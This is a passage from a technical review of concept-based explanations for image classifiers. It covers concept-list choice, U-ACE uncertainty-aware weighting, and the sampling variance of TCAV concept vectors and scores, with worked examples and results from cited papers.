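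The three explanations differ on a photo with a bed but no pillow, adding 2, 0 or 1 to its score. The probe images include no such photo, so they can't show which explanation is right. They do determine the sum of the bed and pillow weights, so a single entry for "bed and pillow" would be stable.

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that varying only the final linear layer explores a small part of the possible models, so different weights for "bed" and "pillow" are only some of the alternatives that the data allow.

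Near-duplicates can cause worse problems than exact ones, as Piratla, Heo and colleagues show in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (2023). Suppose the class score depends on a direction $u$ in activation space, and two concepts lie almost entirely along an unrelated direction $v$. With invented numbers, their scores for an image with activations $h$ are

$$c_1=(0.02\,u+0.98\,v)\cdot h,\qquad c_2=(0.01\,u+0.99\,v)\cdot h .$$

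Neither concept should matter, yet $99\,c_1-98\,c_2$ equals $u\cdot h$ exactly, so a perfect fit gives them weights of 99 and −98. If the next estimate of the two vectors swaps the 0.02 and the 0.01, both signs reverse. (The paper's general formula omits the minus sign.)

Piratla and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network that separates red and green images from blue and white ones. They scored concepts with CLIP, a model trained on images and text that measures how well a phrase fits a picture. The list contained only "red or blue", "blue or red", "green or blue" and "blue or green". Each phrase fits one colour from each class, so none helps tell the classes apart. An ordinary linear fit still gave "red or blue" a weight of −75.4 and "blue or red", which means the same thing, a weight of +21.9.

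### Too many concepts

A long list reduces the risk of leaving something out, but each extra concept is another chance for a false match. Piratla and colleagues analyse this with a simplified classifier whose score depends on one direction $r$ in activation space. Each concept $k$ has an estimated concept vector $\hat v_k$, and the fit looks for weights $b_k$ that bring $\sum_k b_k\hat v_k$ as close as possible to $r$. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each weight depends only on its own vector:

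$$b_k\approx\frac{\hat v_k\cdot r}{\lVert\hat v_k\rVert^2}.$$

Let the one relevant concept have a vector equal to $r$, and let $r$ have length 1. Its weight is then 1. The true vector of an irrelevant concept is perpendicular to $r$ and should get a weight of 0, but estimation errors tilt it slightly towards or away from $r$. Its weight is therefore a random number centred on 0, with some standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that this number stays below 1 is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the relevant concept to rank first, all $n$ irrelevant ones must stay below 1:

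$$P(\text{relevant concept ranks first})=\Phi(1/\sigma)^{\,n}.$$

For an invented $\sigma$ of 0.5, $\Phi(2)$ is 0.977, and the relevant concept ranks first with probability 0.79 against 10 irrelevant concepts and 0.10 against 100. If the ranking uses absolute values, irrelevant concepts with large negative weights can also rank first, and the probabilities fall to 0.63 and 0.01. These results depend heavily on the noise. With $\sigma$ at 0.25 and a ranking by signed weights, the relevant concept ranks first against 2,000 irrelevant ones with probability 0.94.

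The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Independent noise in each of 512 coordinates would also make the estimated vector longer, so dividing by $\lVert\hat v_k\rVert^2$ would keep the weight of an irrelevant concept at around 0.02 or less. Piratla and colleagues' derivation leaves out this lengthening. Weights as noisy as 0.5 must have another cause, most likely concepts that are not perpendicular, such as the near-duplicates above. Such concepts become harder to avoid as the list grows. Once the list has more than 512 concepts, a 512-dimensional layer can't give them all independent directions, and many sets of weights fit equally well.

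The effect occurs in practice. Piratla and colleagues trained networks to tell cars from planes in photos with a small letter U or Z pasted in the corner. Their list had seven car concepts, three plane concepts and the two letters. As they added animal names to this list, up to 50 of them, two ordinary linear methods ranked the twelve original concepts lower and lower.

### U-ACE: less weight for uncertain concepts

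Their remedy, Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations (U-ACE), estimates how reliable each concept's scores are and shrinks the weights of the unreliable ones.

1. Use CLIP to compare each probe image with the name of each concept. Write the similarity as $\cos\theta$.
2. Find the linear function of the classifier's own activations that best reproduces CLIP's scores for that concept across all the probe images. Write the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores as $\cos\alpha$. A value near 1 means that the classifier encodes the concept as CLIP does, and a value near 0 means that it does not.
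3. Give the concept an activation and an error interval for each image, $m\pm s$, with
$$m=\cos\theta\cos\alpha,\qquad s=\sin\theta\sin\alpha .$$
These are the two parts of $\cos(\theta\pm\alpha)$, the range of similarities possible when the classifier's version of the concept lies at an angle $\alpha$ from CLIP's.
4. Average $s$ over the probe images to get $\epsilon_k$ for concept $k$. Before looking at the class scores, assume that the concept's weight follows a normal distribution around zero with variance $\lambda/\epsilon_k^2$. This is the prior.
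5. Combine the prior with the class scores $y_i$ to get the posterior, a normal distribution over the weights. Its mean minimises
$$\beta\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_k w_k m_k(x_i)\Big)^2+\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_k\epsilon_k^2w_k^2 ,$$
where $\beta$ and $\lambda$, both tuned on the probe images, balance the fit against the prior.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP gives two concepts the same similarity to an image, 0.3. The classifier's activations match CLIP well for the first concept ($\cos\alpha=0.95$) and poorly for the second (0.4), so the intervals are 0.29 ± 0.30 and 0.12 ± 0.87. If these widths are typical, the penalty on the second concept's weight is nearly nine times as strong as on the first's. For the comparisons below, Piratla and colleagues ranked concepts by the posterior mean of the weight divided by its standard deviation.

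In the colour experiment, U-ACE gave the four uninformative phrases weights of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. It also kept the original car and plane concepts near the top of the ranking when 50 animals were added to the list. In another version of the colour test, the researchers added 49 fruit names to the four colour names and reported that U-ACE was far more robust than the other methods. Fruit names are imperfect as irrelevant concepts, because CLIP may well associate "cherry" with a red image.

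For larger tests, they compared U-ACE with TCAV and two linear methods adapted from concept bottleneck models. Y-CBM fits the classifier's predictions directly to CLIP's concept scores, while O-CBM first finds a vector for each concept in the classifier's own activations. The scene tests used a classifier like the one in the bedroom example, with 50 scene classes and about 730 concepts. The reference explanation for each scene was a linear fit to human labels. They took its top 20 concepts and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each method moved them in the ranking.

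| Test | TCAV | O-CBM | Y-CBM | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, ADE20k: difference from reference (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Scenes, Pascal: difference from reference (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Objects: known incidental feature in top 10, out of 40 classes | not tested | 14 | 22 | 25 |
| Objects: known incidental feature in top 50, out of 40 classes | not tested | 31 | 29 | 36 |
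| Birds: concepts shared with the reference top 10 | 1.68 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.34 |

The prior accounts for much of U-ACE's advantage in the scene tests. An ordinary Bayesian regression without it had differences of 0.39 and 0.40. Simply strengthening the penalty in O-CBM, a competing method, also brought its scores almost level with U-ACE's, at 0.12 on ADE20k and 0.11 on Pascal. But with that penalty, O-CBM's explanations differed much more between the two collections than U-ACE's did, by 0.46 compared with 0.19.

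The object tests used 2,020 words and measured whether a method found a known feature that often accompanies an object without belonging to it, such as snow with a shovel. They did not measure how many of the method's other top concepts were wrong. Piratla and colleagues give only examples of wrong concepts, including "mower" among Y-CBM's top ten for "gorilla".

The bird results are weak. On average, U-ACE shared 1.34 of its top ten concepts with the reference, while ten concepts drawn at random from the 112 would share 0.89. Fine details of plumage and beaks are probably hard for CLIP to recognise from their names.

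### What the intervals do not cover

U-ACE's posterior describes uncertainty about the weights of the concepts on the list. If "bed" is missing and the classifier encodes pillows clearly, "pillow" gets a narrow interval around a weight that is mostly due to "bed". More probe images make the interval narrower still. Piratla and colleagues prove that U-ACE gives low weights when a list contains only irrelevant concepts, but they assume that these concepts barely overlap with the direction the classifier uses. The proof doesn't cover a good substitute such as "pillow", which overlaps strongly with that direction. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) states a similar condition for its own method of selecting concepts. The method identifies causes when there are no hidden confounders, which requires the initial list to contain all the relevant concepts.

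Adding a redundant concept can push an important one down the ranking. If "bed" and "pillow" always occur together and have equally wide intervals, the U-ACE prior divides the weight equally between them. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, so the posterior leaves the division very uncertain. Each concept's weight then has a smaller mean and a larger standard deviation than "bed" would have alone.

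The angle $\alpha$ measures how far the classifier differs from CLIP, so it cannot reveal an error that they share. If CLIP responds to water when given the word "boat", and the classifier's activations reproduce that response, U-ACE gives "boat" a narrow interval despite the error. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that U-ACE doesn't account for concepts that CLIP represents poorly, which matters most in specialised fields.

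Even for listed concepts, the intervals are only a rough guide. The researchers trained detectors for 215 concepts using human labels and compared their error rates with U-ACE's uncertainty estimates. The 40 concepts with the lowest error rates and the 40 with the lowest U-ACE uncertainty had a Jaccard similarity (the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.29. The two sets shared about 18 concepts, compared with about 7 expected by chance, so the estimates are informative but miss more than half of the concepts that are easiest to detect.

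### Lists from people, datasets and language models

Experts in the subject are usually best placed to write a concept list. A haematologist, for example, could list the features used to classify blood cells. Researchers can also use a dataset's existing labels as the list, such as the roughly 730 concepts in the scene tests. Since the early 2020s, they have also taken lists from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between everyday concepts, or generated them with language models.

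*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gives a complete procedure for generating a list of concepts. A language model receives the name of a class and must return exactly 25 visual concepts, each two or three lowercase words long. The prompt forbids the class name, its synonyms and generic words such as "object". To make later suggestions more varied, the procedure also bans concepts it has already accepted or rejected. It then filters the results by their wording and with CLIP. Each of these rules can change an explanation. For example, the word limit would exclude "bed" from an explanation of "bedroom" but allow "wooden bed".

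Some lists change from one photo to the next. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) combines general concepts for the class with specific ones that a second model generates from the image, so the list is less likely to omit something visible. However, two bedroom photos may have different explanations partly because the second model generated different words for them.

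Explanations based on a text list can use CLIP to match words with images. CLIP converts the image and each concept name into vectors, and their cosine similarity is the concept's score. Nobody has to label photos, so the list can be very long. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which names discovered concepts, uses the 20,000 most frequent English words and examines how the choice of vocabulary affects the level of detail in the names. A list that contains "dog" but no breeds can't produce an explanation based on "terrier".

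The list may also be a poor match for the classifier. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) notes that people and language models usually produce concepts without reference to the training data or the image encoder. The concepts may therefore miss the differences that matter in those images, or be too hard for the encoder to distinguish. Some are not visual at all, such as "spicy" and "loud", which De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) cite in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They instead build their list from discovered concepts and use a language model to name them.

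*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats the freedom to choose the list of concepts as an advantage, because a teacher can use simple concepts and a dermatologist can use clinical ones. That is reasonable when the audience knows who chose the list and why. But a company could use the same freedom to leave "skin colour" off the list before explaining its classifier to a regulator.

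### Explanations from Roman law and random letters

A concept-based model can be accurate even with a poor list of concepts, so accuracy is not a useful check on the list. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested different concept lists in bottlenecks built on a fixed image network. One list contained sensible concepts generated by GPT-3, a language model. Another contained words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, and a third contained 2,500 random strings of letters. On ImageNet100, a set of photos in 100 classes, linear bottlenecks reached over 85% accuracy even with the Roman law terms or the random strings.

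This is possible because the concepts are linear functions of the network's activations, and the class scores are linear functions of the concepts. If $W_c$ turns the activations $h$ into concepts and $W_f$ turns the concepts into classes, the scores are

$$W_f(W_c\,h)=(W_fW_c)\,h=W h .$$

If the list is long and varied enough, the final layer can produce any $W$, whatever the concepts are called. Suppose there are two activations and the score for "bedroom" is $3h_1-h_2$. If "bed" measures $h_1$ and "sky" measures $h_2$, the explanation is +3 bed, −1 sky. Suppose the list instead contains two terms from the Roman law experiment, "jurisprudentes" and "handle", and these measure $h_1+h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$. The explanation becomes +1 jurisprudentes, +2 handle, but every image gets the same score as before, because $(h_1+h_2)+2(h_1-h_2)=3h_1-h_2$.

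A list of random concepts can recover a layer's activations exactly even if it has fewer concepts than the layer has dimensions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves that $m$ random concepts are enough if the activations vary along only $m$ dimensions, under simplifying assumptions such as a linear final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos, bottlenecks with named concepts performed only marginally better than random ones of the same size. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes how a user might notice the problem when a model classifies a cat using "body paint" or "doors", concepts meant for vehicles.

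Explanations can reproduce a model's predictions almost equally well with largely different lists of concepts. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) fitted explanations using random subsets of a 4,751-concept list and counted how often they reproduced CLIP's top prediction. Agreement was 69% with 250 concepts, 89% with 1,000 and 93% with the full list. Across three runs with 1,000 concepts, agreement had a standard deviation of only 0.33 percentage points. The paper reports no spread for the full list, which suggests that each run drew its own subset. If so, two runs would share only about 210 of their 1,000 concepts.

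Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step between the activations and the concepts, so that the two layers no longer reduce to one. With this change, irrelevant concepts lowered ImageNet100 accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Accuracy is then more sensitive to the list, but it still doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningful. The non-linear models scored 82% to 86% with sensible concepts, so a drop of 25 points leaves nearly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

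A model can also classify images accurately from wrong concept predictions, even when the list is sensible. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, the synthetic shapes dataset, because its true concepts are known. They labelled its images automatically with Grounding DINO, a model that searches images for objects described in words, and trained a bottleneck on those labels. It classified almost every image correctly. They then replaced its final layer with the true rule linking concepts to classes, and accuracy fell to 4%, close to the 3% expected from guessing. The original final layer had learned to use incorrect concept predictions. When the labels came from CLIP, the same replacement reduced accuracy from 99% to 54%.

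Random labelling errors did far less harm. With 25% of the true labels flipped at random, accuracy under the true rule was still 98%, because the errors largely cancelled out, which systematic errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, do not do. The 4% figure is probably extreme, since Grounding DINO was trained on natural photos and often failed to detect geometric shapes on a white background.

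A concept's predicted value can also contain more information about the class than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more information about the class the predicted value contains than the concept's true value does. A low result does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful. ECBM, one of the designs tested, scored almost zero because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

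### Checking a list before using it

Tapli and colleagues also offer a way to assess a list before training anything. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores from an image-and-text model, convert the scores into proportions $p_j$ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{100}p_j\ln p_j .$$

Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum, $\ln 100\approx4.61$, means that all 100 fit equally well. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for the GPT-3 list, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller for birds, with 4.31 for the human-defined attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The score can identify a nonsensical list, but it is little help in judging whether a sensible one is complete. It also depends on the model that supplies the concept scores and does not test whether the classifier uses the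 concepts.

Another safeguard is to limit how many concepts can contribute to a prediction. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced the number of effective concepts, the average number used to predict each class, so that researchers could compare models that use the same number. De Santis and colleagues have since extended the measure to count the concepts that contribute to an individual decision. A small limit makes it harder to rebuild the activations from random concepts and gives users a shorter explanation to check. It does not determine which concepts the model uses, because a model limited to five per class can still choose them from a list of thousands, where some irrelevant concepts will fit well by chance and "pillow" may fit as well as "bed".

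## How random sampling changes concept vectors and scores

Two people can use the same classifier, the same layer and the same pictures of striped things and still get different concept vectors for "striped", because each person draws the reference images at random. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore treat the vector as a random quantity, like the average height in a random sample of people. They keep the $n$ concept examples fixed and ask how much the vector varies between draws of $N$ reference images. This matches common practice, because labelled examples are scarce, while reference images can come from any large unlabelled collection.

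### Why the variance falls as 1/N

The simplest case is the difference of means, the basic form of Pahde and colleagues' pattern vectors. With $\bar x$ for the average activation of the concept examples and $\bar z$ for that of the reference images, it is

$$v=\bar x-\bar z .$$

With the concept examples fixed, only $\bar z$ changes between runs, and the variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is $1/N$ times the variance of one draw. Wenkmann and Garreau define the variability of a vector as the trace of its covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of its coordinates. For the difference of means,

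$$\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N},$$

where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations. The variability is zero only if every run gives the same vector, and doubling $N$ halves it.

Logistic regression, the classifier that Wenkmann and Garreau study most closely, has no such exact formula. Their main theorem describes what happens as $N$ grows without limit. If $\beta_N$ is the vector fitted with $N$ reference images and $\beta_\infty$ is the vector it approaches, then

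$$\sqrt N\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathcal N(0,\Sigma).$$

For large $N$, the vectors from different runs form a bell-shaped cloud around $\beta_\infty$. The width of the cloud shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so its variance shrinks as $1/N$. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The reference images surround the average concept example. Whichever direction one moves from that average, some fixed share of the reference images lies further out.
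- The classifier's constant term falls at the right rate to offset the growing surplus of reference images.
- The vector converges to a fixed limit.
- Extremely large activations are very rare. Bounded activations always satisfy this condition.

The theorem assumes rather than proves that concept vectors converge. Under that assumption, it gives the speed at which they converge and the shape of their scatter. Deriving the variance from the theorem also requires a technical condition, which ensures that a few extreme vectors don't dominate the average. Wenkmann and Garreau derive the same $1/N$ rate for support vector machines (SVMs), the linear classifiers that the original TCAV software uses by default.

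### How far the vectors settle in practice

The image experiments used a ResNet-50 and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". At each value of $N$ from 10 to 300, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 vectors, each from $N$ reference images drawn with replacement from a pool of 1,000. They measured the vectors' variability and repeated the procedure ten times. Variability scaled similarly with $N$ in three other image networks and in models for tables, for text, and for images and text together.

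They summarised each experiment with a curve $a/N+b$. The first term shrinks as reference images are added, and $b$ is a floor that remains. If the variance followed $1/N$ exactly, it would fall by a factor of 30 between $N=10$ and $N=300$. The fitted curves imply these factors:

| Vector | Layer | Fall in vector variability | Fall in TCAV score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | layer 2 | 21 | 10 |
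| Difference of means | layer 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistic regression | layer 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | layer 3 | 8 | 10 |
| SVM | layer 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| SVM | layer 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Wenkmann and Garreau describe vector variability as declining roughly as $1/N$ for every type of vector. This fits the difference of means but overstates the decline for the SVM, whose vectors varied nearly as much with 300 reference images as with 10. One likely reason is that the theorems describe the limit of very large $N$ for a fixed number of activations, while a ResNet-50 layer can have more than 100,000 activations, far too many for 300 images to determine. A decline slower than $1/N$ would also look like a floor when fitted over this range, so variability may still fall below $b$ with more images.

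Randomness in the fitting procedure is another possible cause. In a separate test, changing the starting point of the fit had almost no effect, but that test used logistic regression on a small model of income data, so it is weak evidence about SVMs on images. In the same setting, stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on large weights) made the vectors less variable. Part of this reduction may be an artefact, because a heavier penalty also shortens the vectors, and the trace falls with the square of their length. But the TCAV scores, which don't depend on the vectors' length, also became less variable.

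### The sign for one image

For one photo, only some of this variability matters, because the vector can move freely at right angles to the photo's gradient $g$ without changing the concept sensitivity. The variance of the sensitivity is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\,S(x)\approx\frac{g^\top\Sigma\,g}{N}.$$

Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the $1/N$ decline on a single photo of a zebra.

Let $S_\infty$ be the sensitivity that the photo would have with unlimited reference images, and let $\tau_N$ be the standard deviation of its sensitivity across runs with $N$ of them. The probability that a run gives the wrong sign is

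$$P(\text{wrong sign})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|S_\infty|}{\tau_N}\right),\qquad \tau_N\propto\frac1{\sqrt N}.$$

Take an invented photo with $S_\infty=0.02$ and a standard deviation of 0.04 at $N=50$:

| Reference images | Standard deviation | Wrong sign in one run | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Two auditors following identical instructions would contradict each other about this photo more than 40% of the time with 50 reference images, but rarely with 800.

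If $S_\infty$ is exactly zero, adding reference images brings the sensitivity closer to zero, but its sign remains equally likely to be positive or negative, however many are used. An explanation that gives only the sign therefore omits the near-zero value, which correctly indicates that the concept has no effect on the class score in this photo.

Repeated runs aren't needed to find out how uncertain a sign is. For the difference of means, the sensitivity is

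$$S(x)=g\cdot\bar x-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N g\cdot z_j ,$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of reference image $j$. The second term is an ordinary average, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the $N$ values $g\cdot z_j$ divided by $\sqrt N$. In the invented example, a standard deviation of 0.28 among those values gives $0.28/\sqrt{50}=0.04$.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) turns this error into a probability. If $S$ is the measured sensitivity and $\tau$ its standard error, the probability that the true sensitivity is positive is $\Phi(S/\tau)$, assuming all values were equally plausible beforehand. A measured sensitivity of 0.02 with an error of 0.04 gives 0.69. Reporting "striped: positive, probability 0.69" is much more informative than "striped: positive" and takes almost no extra work.

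### Why TCAV scores can stay noisy

A TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images with positive sensitivity to a concept, so it changes when sensitivities change sign. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in many settings the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off, even as the concept vectors continued to stabilize. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivities are at or near zero and keep changing sign after those of the other images have stopped.

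Borderline images could cause a plateau only if they tend to flip together. Independent flips would largely cancel out in a class with many images. But every image in a run shares the same concept vector, so similar images often flip at the same time. For two images with $S_\infty=0$ whose sensitivities have correlation $\rho$ across runs, the covariance of their votes is $\arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. If a share $q$ of a large class consists of such images, the variance of the score can't fall below about

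$$q^2\,\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

For logistic regression at layer 2, the fitted floor was 0.00134, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the score. This formula would produce that floor if 7% of the images were borderline and always flipped together, or if 13% were borderline with a correlation of 0.5. The explanation is therefore numerically plausible.

It is much less plausible that 7% of the images have sensitivities of exactly zero. If the gradient vanishes, the sensitivity is zero in every run, so TCAV always counts it as "not positive" and the image never flips between runs. Otherwise, the gradient must be exactly perpendicular to the limiting vector, which would be a coincidence for even one photo and is far less likely for 7% of a class.

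A sensitivity near zero is enough to produce a plateau over the range tested. Suppose the invented photo had $S_\infty=0.002$ instead of 0.02, with the same noise. The probability of a wrong sign would be 0.49 at $N=10$ and still 0.45 at $N=300$, and the variance of its vote would fall only from 0.250 to 0.248. Reducing the probability of a wrong sign to 5% would take about 54,000 reference images. An experiment that stops at 300 can't distinguish such a photo from one with a sensitivity of exactly zero.

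A plateau caused by near-zero sensitivities eventually ends. If the limiting sensitivities are spread smoothly across zero, the share of images close enough to zero to change sign shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The variance of the score depends mainly on pairs of images that change sign together, so in a large class it falls at about $1/N$. A visible plateau therefore requires an unusual concentration of images near zero or a different cause.

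In the image experiments, however, much of the plateau in score variance probably comes from concept vectors that still varied between random samples. In the fitted curves, score variance fell least for the SVM, whose vectors hardly stabilized, and most for the difference of means, whose vectors stabilized almost completely. At layer 3, the variance of the logistic regression scores fell by a slightly larger factor than that of the vectors. Borderline images may explain why, for the difference of means, the variance of the scores fell less than that of the vectors, by a factor of 10 compared with 21 at layer 2. In one layer of a text model, neither the vectors nor the scores based on the difference of means had a measurable floor in their variance.

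Schnoor and colleagues also tested ten attributes and ten species of bird, using a classifier built on a fixed ResNet-18. They used total budgets of 40, 160 and 400 images, with 250 redraws for each setting. The variance of the class score fell as the budget grew for every scoring method, including standard TCAV, although generally more slowly than $1/N$. Consistent with this, the variance of an image's vote in their mathematical model stays at its maximum of 0.25 only when $S_\infty=0$, and vanishes for any other value. A permanent plateau is therefore possible in theory, but neither set of experiments establishes one.

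### A simpler vector

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means for anyone who needs a stable vector. In their income-data experiments, it had the lowest variability for any given amount of computing time. They also cite *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that it is about 46 times faster than logistic regression, but that paper measured the 46-fold average speed-up against SVMs. In a smaller comparison that included logistic regression, the difference of means was several hundred times faster. On ResNet-50, for example, it took an average of 0.016 seconds per vector, compared with 8.4.

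*FastCAV* subtracts the average of all the images, including the concept examples, from the average of the concept examples, which gives a vector in exactly the same direction as the difference of means. To test the method's stability, Schmalwasser and colleagues fixed 60 examples of each concept and redrew the 60 reference images 30 times. On ResNet-50, the mean cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for logistic regression and 0.40 for the SVM. Accuracy was similar for all three, at 87% to 92%. The fitted curves give the same ranking, which makes it more credible because the studies measured stability in different ways.

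The baseline for the similarity of 0.79 is about 0.5 rather than 0, because all 30 vectors share the same concept average. Even if the 60 "concept" images were a random sample with nothing in common, their average would differ from the overall average by chance, and every run would include that same difference. In a space with many independent directions of variation, the expected cosine similarity would then be about 0.5.

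The simpler vector occasionally fails to detect its concept. In one layer of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, Schmalwasser and colleagues found a concept that the SVM vector identified with 95% accuracy and the difference of means with only 55%. They suspect that this happens when the two averages lie close together relative to the spread of the images. The accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of vectors, and the simpler method did better in most of those cases. It is still worth checking each vector's accuracy, since even a stable vector is useless if it hardly detects its concept.

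### One large run or many small ones

Kim and colleagues originally addressed this instability by computing the TCAV score several times and averaging the results. The average of $s$ independent scores has $1/s$ times the variance of one score. But each run needs its own reference images, so with a fixed supply, more runs mean fewer images per run.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this trade-off with a budget of 2,000 reference images. They divided the images into $s$ separate sets of $2000/s$, computed a vector and a TCAV score from each, and averaged the scores. The variance of the average fell as $s$ increased. They therefore recommend pooling the images to get a stable vector, and splitting them into many runs of modest size to get a stable TCAV score.

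Their fitted curves help to show when splitting is worthwhile. If the variance of one score is $a/N+b$, then dividing a budget of $R$ images among $s$ runs gives an average with variance

$$\frac1s\left(\frac{a}{R/s}+b\right)=\frac aR+\frac bs .$$

Splitting the images into more, smaller runs reduces only the part of the variation due to the floor. For logistic regression at layer 2, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.012 with 10 runs of 200 images and 0.007 with 40 runs of 50. For the difference of means at layer 3, where the floor is small, the same two splits give 0.0065 and 0.0056. Further splitting helps little there, and it adds computing time for iterative methods such as logistic regression.

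Splitting also changes the quantity being estimated, which is Schnoor and colleagues' main objection to it. The invented photo with $S_\infty=0.02$ gets a positive sign with probability 0.999 when all 2,000 images go into one vector, but only 0.69 in runs of 50 images. If every photo in the class were like this one, a single large run would almost always give a TCAV score close to 1, while the average over 40 small runs would be about 0.69. That average would be highly reproducible, but it would reflect the noise in the 50-image vectors. A reader would wrongly take it to mean that the concept counts against the class in nearly a third of the photos.

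Wenkmann and Garreau's advice is therefore sound for getting the same score again, but not for estimating the share of images with positive sensitivity. Scores computed with different run sizes aren't comparable.

Schnoor and colleagues propose computing one vector from all the images and replacing each yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, $\Phi(\kappa S/\tau)$. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives the probability described above. Setting $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same expected result as averaging $s$ runs, without computing them. Under their model, the variance is never larger than that of the average, and for an image with $S_\infty=0$ it is about a third lower. In the bird experiment, standard TCAV was consistently the most variable method, and smoothing had little effect on how the concepts ranked.

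Averaging the sensitivities across runs keeps their sizes, so there is no reason to average only their signs when explaining one photo. For the difference of means, averaging 40 runs of 50 images gives the same result as one run with the same 2,000 images. Separate runs are then useful only for showing the spread, which the standard error already estimates.

### What the significance test establishes

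For $s$ scores with mean $\bar T$ and standard deviation $d$, the statistic in Kim and colleagues' t-test is

$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{d/\sqrt s},$$

and a value beyond about ±2 counts as significant. A significant result means that the average score is unlikely to be exactly 0.5. It does not mean that the effect is large or that a single run is reliable. With an invented standard deviation of 0.05 and 500 runs, an average score of 0.505 is significant, at $t=2.2$.

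A more serious weakness is that the test redraws the reference images but uses the same concept examples in every run, so any peculiarity of those examples looks like a consistent effect. Suppose someone picks 50 random pictures, calls them a concept and computes difference-of-means vectors against 50 reference images at a time. The pictures' average will differ from the overall average by chance, which gives each photo a limiting sensitivity about as large as the noise between runs. For a class whose photos all respond alike, the average score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, the test detects any average outside roughly 0.46 to 0.54, so about 91% of such meaningless concepts would pass the test.

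Real classes are more varied, which would change the figure but not remove the flaw. It is better to compare the score for "striped" with the scores of many random picture sets, each treated as if it were a concept. The "striped" score should differ clearly from those scores as well as from 0.5.

### What more reference images cannot fix

With unlimited reference images, every run would produce the same vector, but that vector would still depend on the concept examples. For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that this limit, $\beta_\infty$, depends on the examples only through their average and their number. A set of striped pictures with a different average leads to a different limit.

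Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept examples as random too. For the difference of means with $n$ concept examples, the covariance is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_x}{n}+\frac{\Sigma_z}{N},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ describes the spread of the concept examples. Adding reference images shrinks only the second term. With 50 concept examples, 2,000 reference images and equal spread in both groups, the concept examples account for 98% of the remaining variance. For the invented photo, a standard deviation of 0.04 would remain even with unlimited reference images. A new set of 50 striped pictures would then give the wrong sign with probability 0.31, the same as a run with only 50 reference images did before. Someone with 50 examples of a concept and 2,000 reference images should therefore spend any further effort on finding more examples.

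In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples while keeping the reference procedure fixed. As the number grew, the concept vectors and the sensitivities of individual inputs became more stable, for images and for the other types of data. The TCAV scores became more stable too, but less regularly. The experiment may overstate the benefit, because each set of examples came from the same limited pool. If the sets were drawn without replacement, larger ones would share more examples, and this alone would make their results more similar. Wenkmann and Garreau also caution that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly. For example, a thousand pictures of zebras would give a stable vector for "striped", but it would probably respond to much more than stripes.

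Repeated sampling also does not address differences caused by the choice of layer. The amount of noise differed substantially between layers in Wenkmann and Garreau's tests, so enough reference images for one layer may be too few for another. And if a concept's influence changes sign between layers, as that of "cross" did in Nicolson and colleagues' synthetic images, extra runs will only make both estimates more precise, without resolving the disagreement.

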